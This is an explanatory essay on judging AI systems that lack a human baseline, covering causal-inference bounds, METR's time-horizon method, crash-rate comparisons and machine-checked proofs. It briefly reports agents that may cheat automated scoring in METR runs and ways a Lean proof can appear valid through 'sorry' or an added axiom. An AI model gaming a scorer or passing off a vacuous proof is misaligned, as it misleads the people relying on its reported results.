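# Judging AI systems that have no human baseline

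## What it means for an AI system to have no human baseline

Evaluators usually compare AI systems with people. They give a group of radiologists or programmers, for example, the same cases as the system, under stated conditions, and measure how well each does. The group's measured performance is a human baseline. A comparator is whatever an evaluator judges a system against, which can be people, an older system, no service at all or a fixed limit. A human baseline is the most familiar kind.

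Some AI systems do work for which nobody has, or could easily get, a human baseline. For example, they read every letter sent to a government department or review every hour of a police force's video, when staff previously checked only a small sample or none at all. Asking whether such a system does better than a person isn't useful, but somebody still has to decide whether to buy it, keep it or switch it off. That decision is harder than it looks because the comparison with people used to serve three purposes at once.

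### Correct, different, acceptable

An evaluator can ask whether a system's outputs are correct, whether using it changed anything, and whether the result is acceptable. The first question requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case, however it is established. The second requires some idea of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had used the system. Measurement alone can't settle the third, because someone has to decide how much error or harm is too much.

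In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "first-order" effects, such as the accuracy of immediate outputs, from "second-order" effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items on which developers score their models, mostly measure first-order effects. Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmarks inform minimum thresholds for acceptability but rarely define what would count as "adequate" for a given policy.

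An AI system's outputs can be correct without having any effect. For example, a fraud detector may be right nearly every time but change nothing because the office's investigators are already two years behind.

With a good human baseline, an evaluator can usually judge from one experiment how accurate an AI system is, whether it improves on the alternative, and whether it is good enough to use. Suppose that clerks in a benefits office sort 1,000 applications and make 50 mistakes, and that an AI system sorts the same 1,000 and makes 30, judged against answers that senior clerks agreed on. The system is right 97% of the time, and it makes 20 fewer mistakes than the clerks who would otherwise have done the sorting. The office had accepted 50 mistakes for years, so the manager hardly needs to defend 30. These answers are useful but not proof, because the senior clerks may share a blind spot and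 perhaps the office should never have accepted 50 mistakes. Without a human baseline, the evaluator needs a separate method for each question.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a partial human baseline for its *Urgent Journal Messages* model. The model scans around 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. Staff used to add such flags by hand, which took over 24 hours, so DWP can compare the model's speed with theirs. For correctness, DWP reports that in 2024 the model's precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) was 15.3% and its recall (the share of all true cases that it flags) was 79.7%.

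Those figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The data for training and testing the model came from the old manual process, in which staff flagged only messages with particular key words. An urgent message without those words may be labelled non-urgent in the data. If the 2024 figures rest on the same kind of labels, 79.7% is the model's recall among the pleas that the old process could detect, and its recall among all pleas is unknown. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real pleas.

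Whether 15.3% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Here, a case manager looks at a message that would have got a reply anyway, which seems a minor burden. But neither figure measures whether fewer claimants came to harm, and DWP publishes no figure that does.

### Four ways a baseline can be missing

Sometimes an AI system has no human baseline because nobody did the task before. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists writers who may need urgent help, for instance because they mention suicide or domestic abuse. DWP calls it a "new and additional service". It runs alongside ordinary casework and replaced no earlier screening of the post, so DWP has no earlier results to compare with the scanner's. The developers tested it on at least 15 made-up documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters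 with the personal details removed. After launch, staff reviewed its outputs daily. This kind of review is good at exposing false alarms, but it will not find letters the scanner missed unless somebody also reads letters it didn't list.

New work of this sort also appears in offices. Anthropic (2025), an AI developer, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with its model Claude would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked whether "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't", and respondents chose from bands twenty points wide, so the 27% is a rough average of guesses about what would have happened without Claude.

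In other cases people did the task, but only for a small sample. The standard example is reviewing police body camera footage. The co-founder of Truleo, which sells software for analysing the footage, told MPR News that most departments review less than 1 percent of it (*Most police body camera footage goes unseen; AI is changing that*, 2023), though a vendor has a reason to want that figure to be low. According to ProPublica, the same software allows the police in Paterson to review all of their footage.

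Even a small sample of human work is very useful for checking an AI system. In New York, auditors had reviewed a few thousand police encounters by hand, out of millions of hours of video. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes how researchers could then check language models against the auditors' findings. When the models sorted the footage, reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops that the manual audits had identified while watching a quarter of what they normally would. But a sample doesn't show how a person would do the whole job, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

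A task can also be too hard for even the best people. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments. Its expert baseline is the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited specialists, at least two of whom tried each task. Once a system does better than those attempts, the baseline still shows that it has passed the experts, but not how much better a perfect answer would be. The experts are also not well placed to catch mistakes in work above their own level.

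Finally, people may have once done a task themselves but now do it only with AI. A human baseline requires people who will still work without that help. One engineer told Anthropic about using its programming tool, Claude Code, "for all my coding".

Missing human baselines are common enough that at least one reporting standard has a rule for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers how developers report tests of what their models can do in chemistry and biology. It requires developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited, or to explain why there is no baseline.

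### A city that reads all its messages

In a hypothetical example, a city receives one million messages a year. Most are about bins, parking and potholes, but a few are urgent pleas from people who will come to serious harm unless somebody acts within days. Staff used to read a random 1%, or 10,000 messages, and acted on any plea they found. The other 990,000 got an automatic acknowledgement. An AI system now reads all one million and sends staff the ones it classifies as urgent pleas, and staff decide what to do.

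Staff found 20 pleas in their 10,000 messages in the last year before the system arrived. Multiplying by a hundred gives about 2,000 pleas a year, although with a count as small as 20, the true number could easily be anywhere between 1,200 and 3,100. We will assume for now that 2,000 is correct. Reading every message, at a minute each, would keep about ten people busy all year. The city could have hired them but never did, so nobody knows how well they would have done.

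For correctness, the figures to ask for are precision and recall. Say that the system passes on 6,000 messages and that 1,800 of them are real pleas. Precision is then 1,800 out of 6,000, or 30%, and recall is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. (How the city could learn these numbers, when nobody has read the messages that the system left out, is a problem in its own right.)

The system's effect is measured by how many more writers get help in time than would have without it. The 1,800 figure doesn't measure this, because it includes some writers who also rang for an ambulance and would have been fine anyway, and others whose messages reached the staff, who then arrived too late.

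To judge whether the system is acceptable, the city can compare the 200 pleas it misses with a limit. About 1,980 pleas a year went unread under the old arrangement, so missing 200 is a large improvement. If the council has promised that no more than 50 will be missed, 200 is a failure. The system might do better or worse than ten hired readers. The verdict depends on which comparison the city uses, and people may well dispute that choice. A full judgement would also weigh the 4,200 false alarms and the fact that a machine now reads everybody's post.

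### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians write the effect of a system on one person as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is that person's outcome with the system and Y(0) is the outcome without it. In the city, let Y be 1 if a writer in danger gets help in time and 0 if not. Every such writer then belongs to one of four types, much like the headache sufferers who do or don't take an aspirin in the example Imbens and Rubin (2010) use to introduce the idea in *Causality*.

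| Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect | What this looks like in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | Staff reach the writer only because the system passed the message on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Help comes either way, say because a neighbour steps in |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Help comes too late either way, or never |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Help would have come, but staff are busy with the system's false alarms |

The −1 row is easy to forget. With 4,200 false alarms a year, it may not be empty.

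Once the system is running, the city can observe Y(1) but not Y(0). The records can't show which of the top two rows a writer who got help belongs to. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, if a child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test, nobody can observe the score the same child would have had after the standard programme.

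An effect compares two outcomes for the same person at the same moment, so Imbens and Rubin insist that last year's outcome is not Y(0). Last year's messages came from other people, perhaps in a milder winter. A before-and-after comparison does not define an effect, but it can help estimate one, given some assumption about what else changed.

The phrase "without the system" also needs to be defined. Imbens and Rubin consider the claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college, and ask whether she would otherwise have joined the army or an artists' colony. For the city, the alternative could be the old 1% sample, the ten readers or a cheap keyword filter. Each alternative gives its own Y(0), and so its own effect. Holland makes the general point that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

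Holland also describes the usual solution, which is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each individual. The average effect equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the first average can come from people who get the treatment and the second from people who don't. If a system reads every message in the city, nobody in the city is untreated, so the average of Y(0) can't come from people there.

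### Bounds

The city can still calculate bounds, because a missing Y(0) can only be 0 or 1. Bounds are the range of values that fit the data when the data are not enough to identify a single value.

Suppose the city somehow knows what happened to all 2,000 writers in danger, and that 1,400 of them got help in time. If none of them would have got help in time without the system, it accounts for all 1,400 rescues. If all of them would have, it prevented 600 people from getting help in time. The system's effect therefore lies between −600 and +1,400 writers, or −30 and +70 percentage points. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the outcomes alone don't rule out any effect between them.

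Further information narrows the range. If emergency records show that 300 of the writers had already got help before staff saw their messages, those 300 would have been all right without the system, and the upper end falls to +1,100. If the city also assumes that the system never keeps anyone from getting help, the lower end rises to zero, though someone worried about false alarms could reject that assumption.

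*Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998) applies the same method to real records of 13,197 young offenders in Utah. Courts had sent 11% of them to residential confinement, and 77% of that group offended again, against 59% of the rest. This gap of 18 percentage points may not be the effect of confinement, because judges choose whom to confine and the two groups may have differed from the start. If we assume nothing about how each offender would have behaved under the other sentence, the reoffending rate would have been between 8% and 97% had the courts confined everybody, and between 53% and 64% had they confined nobody. The effect of confinement on the rate is then anywhere from −55 to +45 percentage points.

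That range is 100 points wide, the same as the city's before it had the emergency records, and data on ten times as many offenders would not have narrowed it. The width comes from outcomes that nobody can see, so only assumptions or a new kind of evidence will reduce it. Manski and Nagin then worked out how the bounds move under different assumptions, and traced common disagreements about sentencing to differences in those assumptions. Two criminologists can do correct calculations from the same Utah records and still disagree even on whether confinement helps or hurts.

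## Human baselines and where they give out

A human baseline is an experiment on people, and evaluators of AI systems often run it carelessly. Developers often claim "super-human" performance based on comparisons with these baselines. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then used it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure how people and models differ.

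### Building a sound baseline

An evaluator first chooses which people the baseline should describe, then tests enough of them on enough cases. The number of cases needed is easy to underestimate when the thing to be found is rare. In the city that gets a million messages a year, about one message in 500 is an urgent plea, so 10,000 random messages contain about 20. If a reader catches 18 of those, their recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values compatible with the data) runs from 70% to 97%. A system with 80% recall could therefore be better or worse than this reader. To test people on 200 pleas, the city would need about 100,000 random messages, which would take one person a year to read.

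The people and the system should then work under the same conditions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, ask for the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and access to tools. *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, is a careful example. The human experts and the AI models both describe their experiments to the same coding model, which carries them out without being told whether a person or a model is asking. Both get 40 hours on a single AI chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they get 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field.

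Testing people and AI systems under the same conditions can still favor one side. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives hired professionals and AI agents nearly the same instructions and tools. But the professionals start each task without the knowledge of the project that people at work usually have. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are therefore probably too long, and are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the code.

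Incentives also affect human performance. METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as they can. Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, while pay per finished task gives them a reason to hand in the first thing that might pass. In the city, a reader who knows they are taking an hour-long test will probably miss fewer pleas than they would on an ordinary afternoon. The city needs to decide which of these performances it wants to measure.

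Finally, the report on a baseline should let readers redo this reasoning, so it should state who took part, how they were recruited, what they were told and paid, and how many attempts failed or were thrown out. The number of failed or discarded attempts can change a result by a third or more, as METR's data show.

### Which people?

Even a well-run baseline answers only for the people in it, and evaluators choose very different people.

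| Baseline | People | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | The share of the sample that the system outperforms |
| METR | Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average | The length of task that the system completes half the time |
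| *TasteVal* | The best attempt on each task from 24 specialists, at least two per task | How much computing the system needs to match a given score |

A broad sample of adults makes sense for Burnell and colleagues because they want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, which they treat as the ability to do what people can do across ten mental faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning. A representative sample would be useless for *TasteVal*, because few of the adults in it could design an experiment on training a language model, and almost any current system would score near the top.

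The city can likewise reach any of three verdicts, depending on whom it compares the system with. Suppose ordinary adults find 70% of the pleas in a test set, trained emergency call handlers find 85% and the best of several experienced social workers finds 95%. A system that finds 90% is then better than the public, slightly better than the call handlers and worse than the best social worker. All three statements are true, and a vendor has reason to publish only the most favorable one.

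Taking the best attempt also makes the baseline depend on how many people tried. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. So *TasteVal* would have been harder to beat with ten experts per task. Its best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It clearly beat this panel, but the result might have been inconclusive against a stronger one. In a check on the seven tasks it did not refuse, Fable 5.1, another strong model, got 1.68 (interval 0.76 to 3.81), which doesn't settle whether it beat the panel.

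*TasteVal* also shows that a human baseline can fail to measure the progress a system makes after passing it. Suppose the experts needed 40 hours of computing to reach their final score and a model reached the same score after 20. The model's multiplier is 2, and it stays 2 however much the model improves in its remaining 20 hours. To tell strong models apart, the developers compare the newest ones with an older model, Opus 5.0, and then convert the result into human units, so the experts mainly supply the unit at the top of the scale.

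The apparent rate of progress depends on the measure there too. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited measure based on human baselines. It expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task the system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. For example, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculate a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

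METR first times people on each task, typically with about four attempts. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after six, the result is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average of the two successes would be 2.5 hours. In a note on the method's limits, one of its main authors at METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25% overall. METR left out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but the note's author concedes that counting them as evidence of a longer task would also raise the times.

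Next, the AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the rate at which its chances fall with each doubling of t. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is one half. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂ t equals α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β).

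If we set β at about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, every doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a horizon of eight hours then has odds of 8 to 1 on a one-hour task, or a success rate of 89%. It succeeds half the time on an eight-hour task, a third of the time on a 16-hour task and a fifth of the time on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is only two hours.

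The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them, which is usually a good deal less time than a person would take. An agent may also reliably succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who wants to hand over work can't tell from the human time which third a task belongs to.

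METR's definition of a task also excludes most of what the city's system does. Reading a million messages at a minute each would take people about 16,700 hours, but METR would count it as a one-minute task done a million times, because many people could divide the work. A long horizon is evidence that an agent can handle long, connected projects, such as debugging a complex program, but not evidence of how well a system reads a million short messages.

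### When a model passes every task

Estimating an agent's time horizon requires some failures. If the agent passes every task, we can infer that its horizon is unlikely to be short, but not how long it is.

Suppose a test has five tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and an agent passes all of them. With β at 0.69, the curve gives the probability of that result for any horizon one cares to try:

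| Supposed horizon | Probability of passing all five tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3% |
| 16 hours | 22% |
| 160 hours | 83% |
| 1,600 hours | 98% |

The fit keeps improving as the assumed horizon grows, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. One failure on the 16-hour task would make the best estimate finite again. A horizon of 1,600 hours, for example, would then give the observed results a probability of only about 1%.

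Strong models still fail a few of METR's tasks, but the fewer they fail, the less reliably METR can estimate their time horizons. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which extends much further above the estimate than below it. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote of the 12-hour estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), "I don't take the specific number literally". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

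When the data constrain the upper end so weakly, choices in the analysis have more effect on the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to complete them to provide a measured baseline. In the January 2026 version of its task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an expert supplied the human time for 29% of all 228 tasks because METR could not get a valid measurement.

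The expert time required explains much of this. Suppose METR wanted fifty tasks of 32 hours each, twice the length at which its estimates became unreliable. Getting two successful times per task would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 expert hours, or nearly two years of work for one person, if every attempt succeeded. If half the attempts failed after the full 32 hours, it would take 6,400 hours. For tasks of a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours, it would take 16,700 hours even with no failures. METR would also need to find skilled professionals willing to spend a month, without AI, on a problem that has no use except as a test.

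METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results for public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if it takes a year to build a new set of tasks and time people on them, the models tested at the end of that year will be able to complete tasks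 about ten times as long as models could at the start.

An estimated human time is a reasonable stopgap, because experts can often tell a two-day job from a two-week one. But it is a forecast of human performance rather than a measurement, which a human baseline provides. As tasks extend further beyond what anybody has been paid to do, the horizon increasingly compares AI systems with experts' opinions about people.

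The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, where people were easier to use as a baseline. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result required anyone to work for a month, but both depend on the judgement of the people who set the standard.

### How far the human times can be trusted

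Three reanalyses from October and November 2026 tested how much depends on the human times.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Human time predicts difficulty well overall, but the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

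Their revised curve predicted held-out results better than the standard one, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship may not stay steady beyond the present tasks, which take people up to 30 hours. It could flatten again at 100 hours, or steepen, and a horizon extrapolated that far would then be wrong with no visible sign of the error.

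*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. METR treats these times as exact, even when they come from one or two people. Allowing for the uncertainty widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by a modest 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be 4 hours or 23.

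The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If METR's contractors all take twice as long as the people we want to compare AI with, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between this year's and last year's is unchanged.

An error that grows with the length of the task doesn't cancel this way. Suppose the true horizon rises from 4 to 16 hours in eight months, doubling every four months. If experts estimate the long tasks at double their real length, the chart will show a rise from 4 to 32 hours, doubling every 2.7 months. METR raises this possibility in its own note, because most of the longer tasks lack measured times. ErnestScribbler suggests a related problem, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test it with the public data.

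*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) likewise lists error in human task times among five possible sources of bias in estimates from METR's repeated runs. It also notes that the two public releases of the data share 155 tasks. Because of this overlap, finding the same trend in both would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

The trend is thus more reliable than any single horizon, at least over the range where METR has timed people. This suits METR's main aim of estimating the rate of progress, but it is less helpful to a manager deciding whether to leave a particular model alone with a particular ten-hour job. The same caution applies when others use the method. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates METR-style horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles and warns that they depend on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task.

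### Should people and AI be compared at all?

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) opposes evaluations that pit people against AI systems. The case for that view is good, because most organisations use people and AI together, and separate scores don't show how well they will do together.

Suppose the city's hired readers would find 85% of urgent pleas and the system finds 90%, so a head-to-head comparison favours the system. If both read every message and the city acts whenever either raises an alarm, their combined recall could be anywhere from 90%, if the readers find nothing the system misses, to 100%, if the two never miss the same plea. If their mistakes are unrelated, it is 98.5%, because both miss only 1.5% of pleas (15% of 10%). The city would learn more from testing the two together than from comparing them. Such comparisons also reward developers for building substitutes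 for people, when a system that catches what people tend to miss might be more useful.

METR's note makes a similar point about its own measure, the time horizon. To estimate how much AI speeds up research from a time horizon, one would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves.

The best argument for testing a system alone is that some systems work alone. The city's system reads a million messages and passes on 6,000, so the staff, however skilled, can't rescue a plea left among the other 994,000. Judging what AI agents might do without supervision also requires knowing what they can do without help. And a team's performance depends on how well its members know the tool, which changes as they learn and as the tool is updated. Burnell and colleagues treat the two kinds of test as complementary, using measurements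 of a system's abilities to help explain its failures and tests in real workflows to decide whether to deploy it. That seems right, although a city with money for only one test should choose the one that more closely resembles how it will use the system.

### Crash rates and human drivers

The comparisons so far have been about ability. For harm, the best human baseline in AI comes from road traffic. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, do a job people have done for more than a century, and police have long recorded how often human drivers crash.

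Researchers at Waymo, an American robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with the records of human drivers in the same areas. In a 2025 paper led by Kristofer Kusano, they reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. The result does depend on making the two sets of records comparable.

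One correction accounts for the type of road. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that people drive 40% of their miles on motorways, with one crash per million miles, and 60% on city streets, with four. Their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi service that uses only city streets and has three crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than people overall, but it has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people do on city streets. Researchers can refine the comparison by giving more weight to the districts and hours in which the robotaxis drive, since some streets are far more dangerous than others.

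Human crash rates also need correcting for unreported crashes. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, has estimated that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, have to report even many minor crashes. If police records show 3.4 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and 32% are missing, the real rate is 3.4 divided by 0.68, or 5. A robotaxi service with a rate of 4 would look worse than human drivers before the correction and better after it. The correction is itself an estimate, and if it's too large, robotaxis will look safer by comparison than they are. A useful check is to compare crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag goes off.

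The choice of which people to compare against matters here, as it does for tests of ability. The average human driving record includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right baseline for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace a cross-section of traffic. Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive home sober would want a stricter baseline.

Very rare harms are still hard to assess, even with all these records. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of human driving, which is too few for a comparison of deaths over that distance to show much.

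The city has no comparable baseline for its messages. Human crash rates can be calculated because people drove and somebody recorded the crashes and the miles. Nobody ever read all of the city's messages, so no one can calculate how often human readers let writers come to harm. The old 1% sample contains only about 20 outcomes a year, all for people whose pleas staff had found. If the city has kept its old messages, it could search them for pleas and try to find out what happened to the writers. That would be worth doing, but it would show what happens when nobody reads a plea, so the comparison would be with having no service at all.

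## Checking results against proofs, later outcomes and planted cases

An evaluator can sometimes establish the correct answer without asking people to do the task. A program can check a proof, later events show whether a forecast was right, and someone who plants an error in a document knows where it is.

Ground truth of this kind can also be more reliable than an expert's answer. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on software tasks from fly research. For tasks without labelled answers, they compared the agents' results with those of the scientists' own code. While preparing the tests, they found bugs in that code that had survived peer review.

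### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each step, no matter who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

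A checker can therefore verify work that is too long for people to read. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second would need about two and a half working years to finish the proof. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accept it.

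Lean's kernel checks that the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the stated definitions and axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists several ways a reader can still be misled about this. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a theorem can appear as proved when something it depends on contains a "sorry". An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. A command that lists every axiom behind a theorem reveals both problems.

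The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. For high-risk cases, it recommends rebuilding the proof in an isolated environment and comparing its theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. The user must still trust Lean's logic and kernel, and whoever wrote the trusted copy.

### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

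The starting point was fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, but a fuzz test covers only the ones it tries. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte files, and trying them all at a million a second would take some 38 billion years.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned 239 of these tests into formal statements. Each states that a compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Claude also patched bugs it found.

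The guarantee is strong, but it applies only to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors, so they run different compiled code. As EconoTimes points out, the proofs don't establish that the libraries have no other bugs. The guarantee doesn't cover functions that none of the 239 tests call, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash. For example, an image library could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy the theorem, unless the original test checked for that.

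Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults, such as an upside-down photograph, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because nothing crashes, so somebody has to state the rule to catch them.

Some useful checks don't require knowing the correct output. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof didn't require specifying what the compressed file should look like. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having a Claude agent attack the program with 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash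 the part that reads ZIP archives, which no proof covered. It also found a memory bug in the runtime, the underlying code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

The results are good evidence that proofs work where people apply them. But a true statement about a program may require little of it. For example, a program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged would also satisfy the compression theorem.

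### When the theorem is the wrong one

AI systems increasingly write the formal statement as well as the proof, and the statement can be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 and asked for a formal version. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true. Anything follows from a false premise, so the proof checker Lean would accept a proof of the formal version.

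Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specification is, but the figures they cite from other researchers support them. One AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed Lean's checks 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5%. In mathematics papers that OpenAI's models wrote, Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem the paper claimed. So a person still has to read the theorem, although that is far less work than reading the proof.

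A correct proof may also add nothing new. According to Novaknown, the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

For the city that receives a million messages a year, a proof could show that the software never loses a message and always sends it either to staff or to the archive. That would be useful, but it would not show that the system recognises urgent pleas, because nobody can write a formal definition that covers them all. Proofs have the same limit for tasks that need judgement, such as designing a useful AI evaluation, where METR had to rely on its own staff's opinion.

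### Scoring forecasts

When an AI system makes predictions, the evaluator can wait and see. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the system gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

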